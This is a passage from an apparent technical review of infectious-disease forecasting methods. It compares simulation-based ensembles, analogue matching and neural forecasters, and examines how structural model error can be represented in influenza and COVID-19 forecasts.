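*Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter* (2026), which includes an application to influenza in Japan, uses a filter that replaces every particle with two new ones when too few are close to the latest count. One new particle has a higher parameter value and the other a lower value. This lets the filter search in both directions, but only after it has missed an observation.

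### The synthetic method of analogues

Particle filters follow each simulation through the whole epidemic, whereas the synthetic method of analogues matches only the last five weekly observations. It looks for similar stretches in a library of simulated outbreaks and uses what happened next in those simulations as the forecast. Murph and colleagues developed the method for new diseases with little or no historical data.

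The library comes mainly from the SIR model, with basic reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2. One SIR run has at most one wave, so the team joined several runs with random gaps between their starting dates, rescaled them and added noise. They then cut the results into 18,387 segments, each with five weeks to match against incoming data and the four weeks that follow.

To compare a segment with the data, the program adds up the absolute differences between their week-to-week changes. It keeps the 4,422 closest segments and uses the median of their continuations. That is almost a quarter of the library, so the matching is less selective than the word "analogue" suggests. The team chose the number of segments, their length and the number of matches by minimising forecast errors on a separate set of simulated outbreaks.

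Murph and colleagues also considered using the 4,422 continuations to produce the prediction intervals, but saw a contradiction. They wanted the library to be as varied as possible, so that it would contain something like any future outbreak. But adding more varied outbreaks would probably widen the intervals, even if the observed data had become no less certain.

They instead put a negative binomial distribution around the median forecast $\mu$, with variance

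$$\mu + \frac{\mu^2}{r}$$

The program estimates $r$ separately for each horizon from the method's own recent errors, and larger errors give a smaller $r$. For a forecast of 200 cases and an $r$ of 10, the standard deviation is about 65, compared with 14 for Poisson noise. The estimate needs about 11 weeks of data. With fewer errors, $r$ tended towards zero, so the team required it to be above 1. At an $r$ of 1, the standard deviation is about as large as the forecast.

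The team tested the method on weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from August 2020 to March 2023, using only the data available on each forecast date. Coverage was close to the stated level throughout, though slightly too high for the 10% to 70% intervals and slightly too low from 80% upwards. This is far better than the coverage of plain SIkJα for influenza, probably because the width of these intervals is based on past errors, as it is for the random forest.

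The method had a better average WIS than 76% of the models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and a smaller average error than 78%. It also beat at least half of the ten strongest models. But Murph and colleagues acknowledge that they had years to develop their method and could see how well it did on the real data, while the hub's teams had to forecast during the pandemic. They do not claim that their method is better than the hub's models.

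Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026), in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, later used the analogues in a combination of nine forecasting methods. They learned the weights for the methods entirely from simulated outbreaks. On 11 real data sets, from measles to COVID-19, the average absolute error was about 12% lower with these weights than with equal weights.

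### Selecting from a scenario hub

Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, select from trajectories that modelling teams have already submitted to the US Flu Scenario Modeling Hub. These trajectories project the coming season under several sets of assumptions, and they take so much work and computing to produce that teams can rarely redo them during the season. The adaptive ensemble keeps the trajectories that best match the hospital admissions observed so far, much as a particle filter would, and updates the selection as new data arrive.

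For both 2023–24 and 2024–25, the adaptive ensemble was more accurate than the hub's original ensemble on several scoring rules, nationally and at finer geographical scales. Some improvement was to be expected, because the adaptive ensemble used data from the season itself and the original projections did not. Comparison with forecasts based on the same data is a harder test. In retrospective short-term forecasts, the adaptive ensemble beat a baseline model in both seasons, which is encouraging, but many FluSight models also do this.

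The selection also gives each scenario a probability, according to how well its trajectories fit. Fiandrino and colleagues report that it could identify the most likely scenarios early in both seasons. This partly addresses the difficulty of judging a projection whose assumptions may never come true. But a scenario with the wrong assumptions can also gain probability if it happens to produce the right curve. If one scenario assumes low vaccine uptake and another a more infectious strain, early admissions data may not be enough to distinguish them.

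The hub's library comes from several models with different structures. When the adaptive ensemble reweights trajectories, it may be shifting weight between models as well as between the settings of one model. Its gains therefore support selecting trajectories as data arrive, but they do not show that selecting from a single-model ensemble would work as well.

### A neural network trained on simulations

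In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network of the same name on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real data. It takes up to 112 weeks of counts and produces forecast quantiles for the coming weeks, without searching a library of simulated trajectories or being fitted further to the disease in question. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) also trains a general forecaster on large numbers of simulated epidemics.

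The simulations come from *Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026), which is both a simulator and a data set. The current release has 500,000 outbreaks covering a billion simulated days. Infections can spread from person to person, through insects or through the environment. Both the equations and the parameters vary between runs, so only some runs have an exposed stage or waning immunity. Transmission rates can change partway through a run, and schools can close. The simulator then adds underreporting, delays and noise to imitate the data a health agency would see.

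The tests cover six diseases. This table shows how Mantis did, with the best relative WIS among the other models tested:

| Target | Mantis, relative WIS | Best other model | Mantis, 50% coverage | Mantis, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US states | 0.63 | 0.61 | 51% | 91% |
| Influenza admissions, local | 0.86 | 1.00 | 51% | 92% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.88 | 0.97 | 46% | 89% |
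| Dengue | 0.80 | 1.04 | 47% | 90% |
| Smallpox | 0.84 | 1.04 | 45% | 87% |
| Scarlet fever | 0.81 | 0.95 | 47% | 91% |
| Hepatitis B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 47% | 90% |

The COVID-19 test is the most demanding because its comparison models include entries to the CDC's forecast hub. Mantis had the lowest average error, just ahead of the hub's ensemble, though the ensemble had a slightly better weighted interval score (WIS). For the other diseases, the comparison models were two standard statistical methods and a smaller neural network, so the influenza results do not show how Mantis would have ranked in FluSight.

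The coverage figures are relevant to Murph and colleagues' objection. Mantis learned its quantiles only from simulated outbreaks, so the width of its intervals reflects how much the simulations varied after similar histories. A more varied training set would in principle widen them, but the 95% intervals were only slightly too narrow for all seven targets. So a simulated library can produce reasonable intervals, at least if it includes changing transmission and realistic observation noise, which the SIkJα ensembles left out.

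Dudley and colleagues also trained the same network on real COVID-19 data alone, retraining it as the pandemic went on. Its average error was 262% higher than that of the version trained on simulations. A few months of one epidemic provide very little data for training a large network, so this is strong evidence that the simulations helped.

All of these tests were retrospective. Mantis was not trained on COVID-19 data, but its designers knew about the pandemic and wanted their simulations to range from seasonal influenza to epidemics like COVID-19. A team in January 2020 might have chosen a narrower range.

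The good hepatitis B score is also limited evidence that Mantis can handle unfamiliar kinds of disease. Hepatitis B can last for years, while the longest average infectious period in the training simulations was ten days, but as Mantis's developers point out, the hepatitis B counts mostly fluctuated around a steady level. Mantis's timing was worse for dengue in the Brazilian state of Alagoas, where it forecast the 2004 surge at about the right height but 18 weeks early.

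### Futures missing from the library

Reweighting cannot move the average forecast outside the range of the simulated trajectories. In the three-trajectory example, the forecasts for week four are 242, 342 and 471 admissions. Whatever their weights, the average will be between 242 and 471, so the ensemble cannot forecast a fall from the current 165.

Matching short segments loosens this limit. A library of single SIR waves contains no season with two peaks, but it contains growth, peaks and declines. The synthetic method of analogues needs only nine weeks at a time to resemble something in the library, and it can match a different simulated outbreak each week. Murph and colleagues still expect it to work only if the true segment, including the part that has not happened yet, is within the library's range. Mantis can generalise between simulated outbreaks, but faults in the simulations carry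 over to it. For instance, Reservoir does not include people becoming more cautious as cases rise or hospitals running out of beds.

Matching may give a simulated trajectory too little weight until it is too late to help the forecast. Suppose that admissions fall after schools close for Christmas in 5% of the simulated outbreaks, and that these outbreaks look like all the others until the closure. Matching recent counts leaves their share at about 5%, so they hardly affect the median forecast. The data can raise that share only after admissions start to fall. Before then, the share depends on how often the modeller chose to simulate a closure, so a forecaster who knows the school calendar would have to raise it by hand.

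## Why varying parameters misses structural error

In a single-model ensemble, the equations limit which curves there are to weight or match. To see what this leaves out, write the real count at time $t$ as

$$y(t) = f(t,\theta^*) + \delta(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $f(t,\theta^*)$ is the model's output with its best parameter values, $\delta(t)$ is the structural error and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. *Definition of Term*, in the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, gives the same definition of structural error, or "model discrepancy".

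A single-model ensemble replaces $\theta^*$ with many other values of $\theta$. This shows how much $f$ depends on the parameters, but every curve still leaves out $\delta$. The real count may happen to fall within the range of the curves, but varying $\theta$ does not guarantee it.

### Variance within and between structures

Two models can fit the same early data and disagree about the rest of the epidemic. Suppose infections are growing at a rate $r$ of 0.1 per day and people stay infectious for ten days on average, so $\gamma$ is 0.1. In the SIR model, early growth is $\beta-\gamma$, which makes β 0.2 and $R_0$ 2. In the SEIR model, if people leave the exposed stage at a rate $\sigma$ of 0.2 per day, after five days on average, the same growth implies a higher reproduction number:

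$$R_0 = \left(1+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right) = 1.5 \times 2 = 3$$

The final-size formula then gives these totals per 1,000 people, for three growth rates that the early data might allow:

| Growth rate per day | Infected, SIR | Infected, SEIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 767 | 921 |
| 0.10 | 797 | 940 |
| 0.11 | 822 | 955 |

The two ranges do not overlap. A forecaster who ran only the SIR model would report a standard deviation of about 22 infections, with no sign that adding an exposed stage would raise the total by more than 100.

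The law of total variance, which earlier separated the spread of the curves from the noise around them, also separates structures. If $M$ is the model structure, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid M]\big)$$

The first term is the average variance within a structure, and the second is the variance between the structures' mean forecasts. With equal weight on all six totals in the table, the variance within structures is about 350 and the variance between them is about 5,140. The second term makes up 94% of the total variance, and the standard deviation is 74 instead of 22.

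A single-model ensemble has only one $M$, so the second term is always zero. Running more parameter values improves the estimate of the first term but leaves the second at zero. The 94% figure applies only to this example, because it depends on which structures the forecaster includes and how much weight each gets.

A forecaster can also lose the variance between models when combining several of them. Howerton and colleagues compare two ways of combining a forecast that has a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10 with one that has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the forecasts' probabilities keeps the variance between them and gives a standard deviation of about 12.7. Averaging their quantiles gives 7.5, because it treats the gap between the models as random error that should cancel out.

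### Outcomes with zero probability

Nobody leaves the recovered group in the SIR model, so each person catches the infection at most once. In a city of a million people, no values of β, γ or the starting numbers can produce more than a million infections.

Now suppose that immunity really lasts a year on average, so people return to the susceptible group at a rate $\omega$ of 1/365 per day. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the number of infectious people eventually settles at

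$$I = N\left(1-\frac{1}{R_0}\right)\frac{\omega}{\omega+\gamma}$$

That is about 17,800 people at any time, with about 1,780 new infections a day, or 650,000 a year. Within a few years the total number of infections passes a million. This outcome happens in none of the curves in an SIR ensemble, so the ensemble gives it a probability of zero however the forecaster weights the curves.

In their Dutch exit-strategy model, Gugole and colleagues simulated a million people for 550 days and assumed lifelong immunity after infection. No setting for the uptake of distancing measures or the speed of contact tracing could therefore produce a run in which someone was infected twice. The assumption may be harmless over 550 days if few people lose their immunity in that time, but it would be a poor basis for planning hospital capacity over ten years.

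A related limit, more important for single-season forecasts, is that an SIR run has at most one wave. A season with two peaks therefore also has zero probability under the ensemble, even if its total number of infections is well within the model's range.

Most structural errors do not create sharp bounds like these. Often the model could produce the real outcome with some parameter values, but fitting moves the ensemble away from those values.

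### How fitting absorbs the error

When modellers fit a wrong model, its parameters shift to make up for whatever the equations lack. The statisticians Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan demonstrated this in 2014 with an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work $y$. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the equations and the results. The model is a straight line, $y=\theta x$, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction:

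$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

The true efficiency here is 0.65, the slope at very low effort, where friction hardly matters. At an effort of 4, friction reduces the work by a sixth.

The experiment took noisy observations of the real machine and fitted the straight line to them, with no allowance for friction. These are the estimates of θ for different amounts of data and ranges of effort, with standard deviations in brackets:

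| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate barely moves as data accumulate, while its standard deviation shrinks. The true value of 0.65 is 3 standard deviations away with 11 observations and almost 7 with 91. With unlimited data, the modeller would be certain of a wrong number. (*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) repeats the calculation for almost the same range and gets a limit of 0.566.)

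The incorrect efficiency estimate also depends on the range of effort over which the modeller collected data. Friction is stronger at high effort, so the best-fitting straight line is flatter there. Two teams with excellent data from different ranges would get different, incorrect estimates of the same machine's efficiency.

The modeller may not notice the problem from how well the model fits the data. O'Hagan points out that even for this machine, a modeller needs a lot of data to see that the real relationship is curved.

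The convergence to a wrong value is a general result. If $G$ is the true distribution of the data and $F_\theta$ is the distribution under the model, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta D_{KL}(G, F_\theta)$$

under some mathematical conditions that *Inference for misspecified models* leaves unstated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much less probable the model makes the data, on average and on a logarithmic scale, than the true distribution does. The estimate therefore ends up at the least bad value. Its random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations, just as it would for a correct model.

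The false precision also affects the forecasts. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) ran a wrong model with its posterior parameter values, as an ensemble forecaster would. The spread of the predictions shrank as data points were added, and it did not cover the gap between the model and the truth.

A wrong model can look more precise than a correct one. In an example in *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019), an inadequate model with a constant correction gave a narrower interval for a parameter than the true model did, but that interval did not contain the true value. Larger structural errors tend to push estimates further from the true values. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simple blood-flow model to data simulated from a more detailed one, and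 the error in the estimate of one resistance grew as the difference between the two models increased.

O'Hagan's other example looks more like an epidemic. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium does, so its temperature rises to a peak and falls. The fitted curve also has one peak, but its equation is slightly wrong. Each row shows a fit to 91 observations:

| Data from time | Estimated time of peak | Estimated height of peak |
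|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 (0.47) | 19.42 (1.55) |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 (0.13) | 14.75 (0.38) |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 (0.04) | 11.85 (0.08) |
| True value | 2.24 | 12.17 |

When fitted to data up to time 2, just before the real peak, the model predicts a peak that is far too late and 21% too high. Even with data from well after the peak, the true peak time and height are each at least four standard deviations from the estimates. An ensemble drawn from any of these fits would contain almost no curves with the right peak.

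Compensation also occurs with real influenza data. Yang and Shaman used a single-strain model, although several strains often circulate in one season and cause separate waves. To match some of the records, one of their filters estimated an infectious period of more than ten days, which they consider too long. The long infectious period probably helped the model stretch one wave over a season that had more than one. These overestimates became less common when they reset the susceptible share in a few trajectories, because adding susceptible people mimics the arrival of a new strain more closely.

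The effect on a forecast can be large. In the earlier influenza example, the weekly growth factor fell from 1.25 to 1.10 as admissions went from 150 to 165. Suppose this happened because schools closed for a week. A model without school closures can reproduce the slowdown only through some other cause. If the size of the susceptible population is adjustable, that cause can be a shortage of susceptible people. In that fit, the first 150 admissions lowered the growth factor by 0.15, so each further admission lowers it by 0.001. The model then forecasts 154, 120, 80 and 46 admissions for the next four weeks. If schools reopen and growth returns to 1.25, the real number in the fourth week will be 403.

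### When changing parameters is enough

Parameter changes can sometimes imitate a different structure. An SIR model with a β of 0.15 and a 20-day illness grows at 0.1 per day, has an $R_0$ of 3 and infects 940 people in 1,000, just like the SEIR model above. An SIR ensemble with a wide enough range for γ would therefore have included the SEIR total.

The two models still differ near the end of the epidemic, when infections halve about every 17 days in this SIR model and about every 10 days in the SEIR model. A forecast of when a hospital can close its extra ward would be wrong, even though the forecast of the season's total would be right.

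Doctors in this example know that people are infectious for ten days, so a careful modeller would use a narrow range around that and leave out a 20-day illness. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which have true values that matter in their own right, from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit. Treating γ as a tuning parameter makes the ensemble more flexible, but the value of γ then no longer describes the illness, so it would be a mistake to use the fitted 20 days to decide how long patients should isolate.

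Another reply is that a flexible model contains simpler ones as special cases. The general form of SIkJα reproduces both SIR and SEIR with the right weights on past infections, and a model with waning immunity becomes the SIR model when ω is zero. If a modeller varies ω from 0 to 1/365, the ensemble can include totals above a million. The difference between structures is then a difference between parameter values, and its variance moves from the second term of the formula to the first.

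This works for any process the modeller has thought to include, if the values that matter get reasonable weight. The ensemble still omits processes outside the larger model, such as a school closure halfway through a SIkJα forecast. The added parameters may also be hard to estimate. In the first months of an epidemic, before many people have lost their immunity, case counts contain almost no information about ω. The spread of the long-term forecast then depends mostly on the prior for ω, but the forecaster can see that prior and change it.

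The best defence of single-model ensembles for weekly forecasting is that a short forecast needs only a locally adequate model. The machine illustrates this well. A straight line fitted to unlimited data on efforts up to 2 has a slope of 0.605, and its predictions get worse with distance from the data:

| Effort | Real work | Predicted work | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | −2% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.21 | +2% |
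| 4 | 2.17 | 2.42 | +12% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.63 | +21% |

Within the range of the data, the wrong slope predicts better than the true efficiency would. At an effort of 2, the true efficiency of 0.65 gives 1.30, which is 10% too high. Fitting a parameter so that it compensates for the model's structural error can therefore improve predictions of what happens next, even though it makes the parameter's true value harder to learn.

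Epidemic forecasters who refit every week similarly keep their models close to the data. While an epidemic grows exponentially, the SIR and SEIR models forecast the same number of infections for next week, so choosing the wrong one doesn't affect the forecast. The wrong choice causes errors at turning points, when the near future stops resembling the recent past. The model of the heated object could match the early rise and still put the peak at more than twice the right time. Hospitals most need a forecast around the peak, which is also when FluSight's errors were largest in 2024–25.

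A locally adequate model can still produce an ensemble with an unsuitable spread. With unlimited data, every line in the machine's ensemble has a slope of 0.605, so the ensemble has no spread and does not cover the 2% error. In practice, observation noise may be large enough to hide an error of that size in a one-week forecast. FluSight's coverage figures combine too many kinds of error to show how often this happens.

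### Tests on climate models

*Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) compared two multi-model ensembles from CMIP3, an international collection of 20 climate models, with four single-model ensembles. Each single-model ensemble used a different climate model and varied between 13 and 31 of its parameters.

The team compared the simulations with recent observations of nine variables, including surface temperature, rainfall, air pressure at sea level and several measures of radiation at the top of the atmosphere. For two of the ensembles, it also checked the temperature trend from 1960 to 1999. It estimated the errors in the observations from the difference between two data sets, and added random noise to the simulations to allow for them.

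The team then made a rank histogram for each variable from all the points on a global grid, with 11 bars so that ensembles of different sizes would be comparable. A variable failed if a statistical test rejected a flat histogram at the 5% level:

| Ensemble | Type | Runs | Parameters varied | Variables that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3, full ocean | Multi-model | At least 10 | None | 0 of 10 |
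| CMIP3, simplified ocean | Multi-model | At least 10 | None | 1 of 9 |
| HadCM3 | Single-model | 17 | 31 | 2 of 10 |
| HadSM3 | Single-model | 128 | 31 | 3 of 9 |
| MIROC3.2 | Single-model | 32 | 13 | 6 of 9 |
| NCAR CAM3.1 | Single-model | 100 | 15 | 8 of 9 |

(One of the paper's tables appears to swap the numbers of runs for HadCM3 and HadSM3, two closely related models. The figures here follow its text.)

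The one multi-model failure could easily be due to chance, since the team ran 19 tests on those two ensembles. The multi-model histograms were mostly flat or slightly higher in the middle, so these ensembles were, if anything, too wide. All four single-model ensembles failed on sea-level pressure and on sunlight under clear skies, with observations of both falling outside the range of the runs over much of the globe.

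More runs did not solve the problem. The HadCM3 ensemble had 17 runs and failed on two variables, while NCAR's had 100 runs and failed on eight. Varying more parameters may have helped, because the two ensembles that varied 31 parameters did better than those that varied 13 and 15. But the ensembles also differed in their equations and in how the modellers chose the parameter values, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations.

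Different parameter changes might have covered the observations that these ensembles missed. The modellers had mostly varied parameters that affect clouds, whereas pressure and clear-sky radiation depend more on how air and water vapour move. Yokohata and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the narrow ranges are a basic feature of single-model ensembles or a result of which parameters the modellers varied and how. Three of the four single-model ensembles also passed on two important variables, temperature and rainfall.

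The test has weaknesses too. Neighbouring grid points are so similar that the team treated the whole globe as about ten independent observations, few enough that the test can miss moderate faults. Modellers had also partly adjusted all six ensembles to match observations beforehand. Good agreement with the present climate does not guarantee a reliable forecast of a future one.

These results are good evidence that a large single-model ensemble can be much too narrow, but the numbers do not apply to epidemics. The climate test compared long-term averages across the globe, while an epidemic forecaster needs the right count in a particular week. Epidemic models are also much simpler than climate models, and people change their behaviour in response to an outbreak, which has no close equivalent in atmospheric physics.

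Epidemic forecasters also cannot assume that a collection of models will be as varied as the CMIP3 climate models, and even those had errors in common. Both ensembles tested on the temperature trend overestimated warming over the Pacific and South America, and their error maps looked very similar. If every model in an epidemic hub omits the same change in behaviour, the variance between the models will not include it either.

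FluSight's influenza forecasts allow a more direct comparison of one model with many. The gap was sometimes small, as in 2021–22, when the coverage of PSI-DICE, a single model, was close to that of the multi-model ensemble.

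## Ways to represent structural error

Forecasters who know that a model's equations are incomplete can still represent some of the resulting error in the forecast. They can add a term for the error, let the transmission rate change over time, run alternative equations inside the same program, or combine several separate models. All four methods can widen the range of possible futures, but they depend on assumptions that forecasters can rarely check with one season's data.

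### A term for the model's error

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating the discrepancy, δ in the last section's equation, together with the parameters. They treat δ as an unknown curve and use it to correct for the gap that remains between the data and the model's best fit. They tried the method on measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk, Russia.

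The forecaster can't estimate the discrepancy curve without first making assumptions about it. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The forecaster specifies how large the discrepancy usually is and how quickly it can change. The process has an average of zero, so before seeing any data the forecaster expects the model to be too low as often as too high.

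Suppose this week's influenza admissions are 30 above the fitted curve. The forecaster has assumed that discrepancies have a standard deviation of 30 admissions and that discrepancies $k$ weeks apart have a correlation of $e^{-k^2/8}$, which is 0.61 for two weeks. If we ignore noise in the counts, the standard formulas give:

| Weeks ahead | Expected discrepancy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
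| 1 | +26 | 14 |
| 2 | +18 | 24 |
| 4 | +4 | 30 |

The correction has almost disappeared after four weeks, and the term then does little except widen the forecast. In the four-trajectory example, the curves had a standard deviation of 45 admissions four weeks ahead. Adding this discrepancy raises it to 54. Assuming discrepancies twice as large would raise it to 75, and a forecaster could hardly tell from a few weeks of data which assumption was better.

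The data alone also cannot distinguish the discrepancy from the parameters. For any value of the transmission rate β, some discrepancy curve makes the model match the data, so a β that is too high with a negative discrepancy may fit as well as the true β with none. The forecasts from these two fits will differ, because the discrepancy returns to zero in the forecast while β is still too high.

### Learning the discrepancy from earlier seasons

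Past seasons can show the direction of the error as well as its size. In *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy*, Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues (2017) studied the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. They fitted an SIR curve to each of 16 seasons between 1998 and 2015, leaving out the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. The best-fitting curves were usually too low at the start and end of the season and around the usual peaks, and too high in between.

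The SIR model's most regular error came around New Year. In all 16 seasons, the share of visits fell from the 13th week of the season to the 14th. The 13th week was the peak in six seasons, but in the other ten the share later rose to a higher peak. An SIR curve cannot fall and then rise again. One proposed explanation for the dip is that people infect each other less over the holidays, though Osthus and colleagues point out that a forecaster can use the dip without knowing its cause. They also note that the data depend on more than transmission, because they include patients with other illnesses that look like influenza, so even a perfect model of transmission could have systematic errors.

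Their forecasting model splits the discrepancy in two. If $I_{j,t}$ is the infectious share from the SIR model in week $t$ of season $j$, and $\pi_{j,t}$ is the true share with influenza-like illness, then

$$\text{logit}(\pi_{j,t}) = \text{logit}(I_{j,t}) + c_t + d_{j,t}$$

The logit of a share $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and adding the corrections on this scale keeps the corrected share between 0 and 1. The term $c_t$ is the same in every season, while $d_{j,t}$ is specific to one season. For example, if the SIR share is 3%, $c_t$ is 0.2 and $d_{j,t}$ is −0.05, the corrected share is about 3.5%.

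The common term makes this useful for forecasting. In November, no data exist yet on this winter's New Year dip, but $c_t$ already contains the dips of earlier winters. The random forest for SIkJα also learned from past errors, but it could not do this because the date was not among its inputs. A discrepancy flexible enough to match any past curve gives little guidance about the future. The split limits this overfitting because sharing one part of the discrepancy across seasons keeps that part from fitting the noise of a single year.

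Osthus and colleagues report that their model beat every entry in the CDC's 2015–16 forecasting challenge. They made the comparison after the season, which gave them an advantage over teams that forecast in real time. The ranking also compares whole models, which differed in much more than their treatment of structural error. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024) tests the discrepancy term more directly. Its model first fits a curve to visits for influenza-like illness, then uses the result to forecast hospital admissions. Including a discrepancy term in the first part greatly improved the forecasts.

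Both models need several earlier seasons of the same kind of data. A new disease has none, and US hospitals have had to report influenza admissions only since February 2022. The common term can also represent only errors that recur at the same time each year, such as those around Christmas, and not those caused by a new strain that arrives in November one year and in February another. Leaving out the pandemic seasons was reasonable for ordinary winters, but the learned discrepancy therefore does not measure how wrong an SIR curve is in a pandemic.

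### Transmission rates that change over time

A discrepancy term corrects the model's output but leaves the simulated epidemic unchanged. If observed admissions are higher than the model predicts, the extra patients infect nobody in the simulation and do not reduce its number of susceptible people. A modeller can instead represent the error in the equations by letting the transmission rate vary at random.

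Dureau, Kalogeropoulos and Baguelin (2013), in *Capturing the time-varying drivers of an epidemic using stochastic dynamical systems*, do this in an SEIR model. The logarithm of β follows a Brownian motion, the continuous version of the random walk that some of the particle filters used:

$$\log\beta_{t+h} = \log\beta_t + \sigma\sqrt{h}\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal random number and σ controls how quickly the rate can change. They expect the random part to absorb errors in the model's structure, which the modeller can then examine.

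They applied the method to the 2009 influenza pandemic in England. By 1 August the first wave was declining and schools had closed for the summer. If the wave was declining because enough people were already immune, no second wave would come. If it was declining because the holidays had reduced contact between children, the virus could return when schools reopened in September. An SEIR model with a fixed transmission rate β can reproduce the decline only through immunity.

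Dureau and colleagues used data up to 1 August and assumed ten infections for every estimated case. They found a probability of more than 97.5% that β had fallen since mid-July. Immunity alone could explain the decline only if there had been about 70 infections per case, which they considered unrealistic. A second wave did follow in the autumn. They did this analysis after the pandemic, but a modeller could have done it at the time.

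This is good evidence that a varying rate can reveal a process missing from the equations, but predicting the second wave required knowing that schools would reopen. A random walk doesn't include that information, so its median forecast on 1 August would have kept β at its holiday level.

Every model of this kind therefore needs a rule for the future course of the rate. Dureau and colleagues mention a random walk with no preferred direction, a process that returns to a long-run level, and a seasonal wave. To see how much the rule matters, take the state with 165 influenza admissions this week and growth of 10% a week. Let the logarithm of the weekly growth factor change at random each week, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1:

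| Rule for the growth factor | Weekly standard deviation | Median in four weeks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.05 | 242 | 141 to 413 |
| Random walk | 0.1 | 242 | 83 to 707 |
| Moves halfway back to zero growth each week | 0.1 | 180 | 98 to 334 |

Each of these intervals is wider than the range of the four fixed-rate trajectories (280 to 386), and all three rules allow growth to turn into decline partway through the forecast. But a modeller could use a few months of data to defend any of them.

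Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, used models with a random walk to forecast a simulated outbreak in which β almost tripled over two weeks. The 21-day forecasts started just before the rise. None of the models predicted it, but their 95% intervals contained the count on all 21 days, so the random walk had made the forecasts wide enough. It may have made them too wide, because the intervals reached 100% coverage in almost all of the simulated tests, though each test covered only one 21-day period.

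### Rates from a neural network

A neural network can also supply the changing rates. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first describes designs that failed, including one in which a network learned the rates of an SIRS model from the infection curve. This design forecast simulated SIRS epidemics well but could not follow real influenza-like illness through several waves.

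The EpiNode model splits the past infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal part and a remainder. Neural networks turn these into rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity, and the SIRS equations turn the rates into a forecast. For future dates, EpiNode extends the trend in a straight line, repeats the last seasonal cycle and keeps the remainder at its past average.

Su and colleagues also tested EpiNode on epidemics from models with a different structure. On data from an SEIRS model, which has an exposed stage that EpiNode lacks, its error was 63% lower than that of the next best method. On SIR data it was 27% lower. The SIR data are a weaker test of structural differences, because an SIRS model becomes an SIR model when immunity never wanes. The competing methods ran with their default settings, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

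EpiNode's forecasts were more accurate than the rates behind them. In simulated data with changing rates, it found the correct direction of change 67% of the time for transmission, 51% for recovery and 41% for loss of immunity. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The rates partly compensate for what the equations leave out, as fitted parameters do in simpler wrong models. EpiNode also produces a single curve with no measure of uncertainty. It may reduce structural error, but a forecaster would have to set the width of the prediction interval another way, such as from EpiNode's past errors.

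### Errors that grow inside the model

*Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* (Pei and Shaman, 2017) uses "structural errors" in a different sense, to mean a regular pattern in how small errors grow as a compartmental model runs. In an SIR model, for instance, a run that starts with slightly too many infectious people gives too many infections before the peak and too few after it, because its epidemic comes early.

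Pei and Shaman find such patterns with error breeding, a technique that weather forecasters also use. The modeller runs two copies of the model from slightly different starting points, lets the gap between them grow, shrinks it back to its original size and repeats. After several rounds, the gap points in the directions in which errors grow fastest. Correcting for this pattern, together with a statistical filter, substantially improved retrospective influenza forecasts for 95 US cities. Forecasts of the peak's timing and height and the total number infected were better up to ten weeks ahead.

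In *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, Pei, Cane and Shaman (2019) then used the fastest-growing directions to choose the ensemble's starting conditions. This gave the ensemble a more suitable spread and improved forecasts of incidence one to four weeks ahead in the same cities.

These gains are real, but they do not address processes missing from the model. Both copies in the breeding experiment use the same equations, so the gap between them cannot reveal a school closure or a second strain that the equations leave out.

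### Switches inside one model

If modellers can name the process they are unsure about, they can run the model with and without it. Waning immunity is a natural example, because one program can run both versions by changing the rate of waning.

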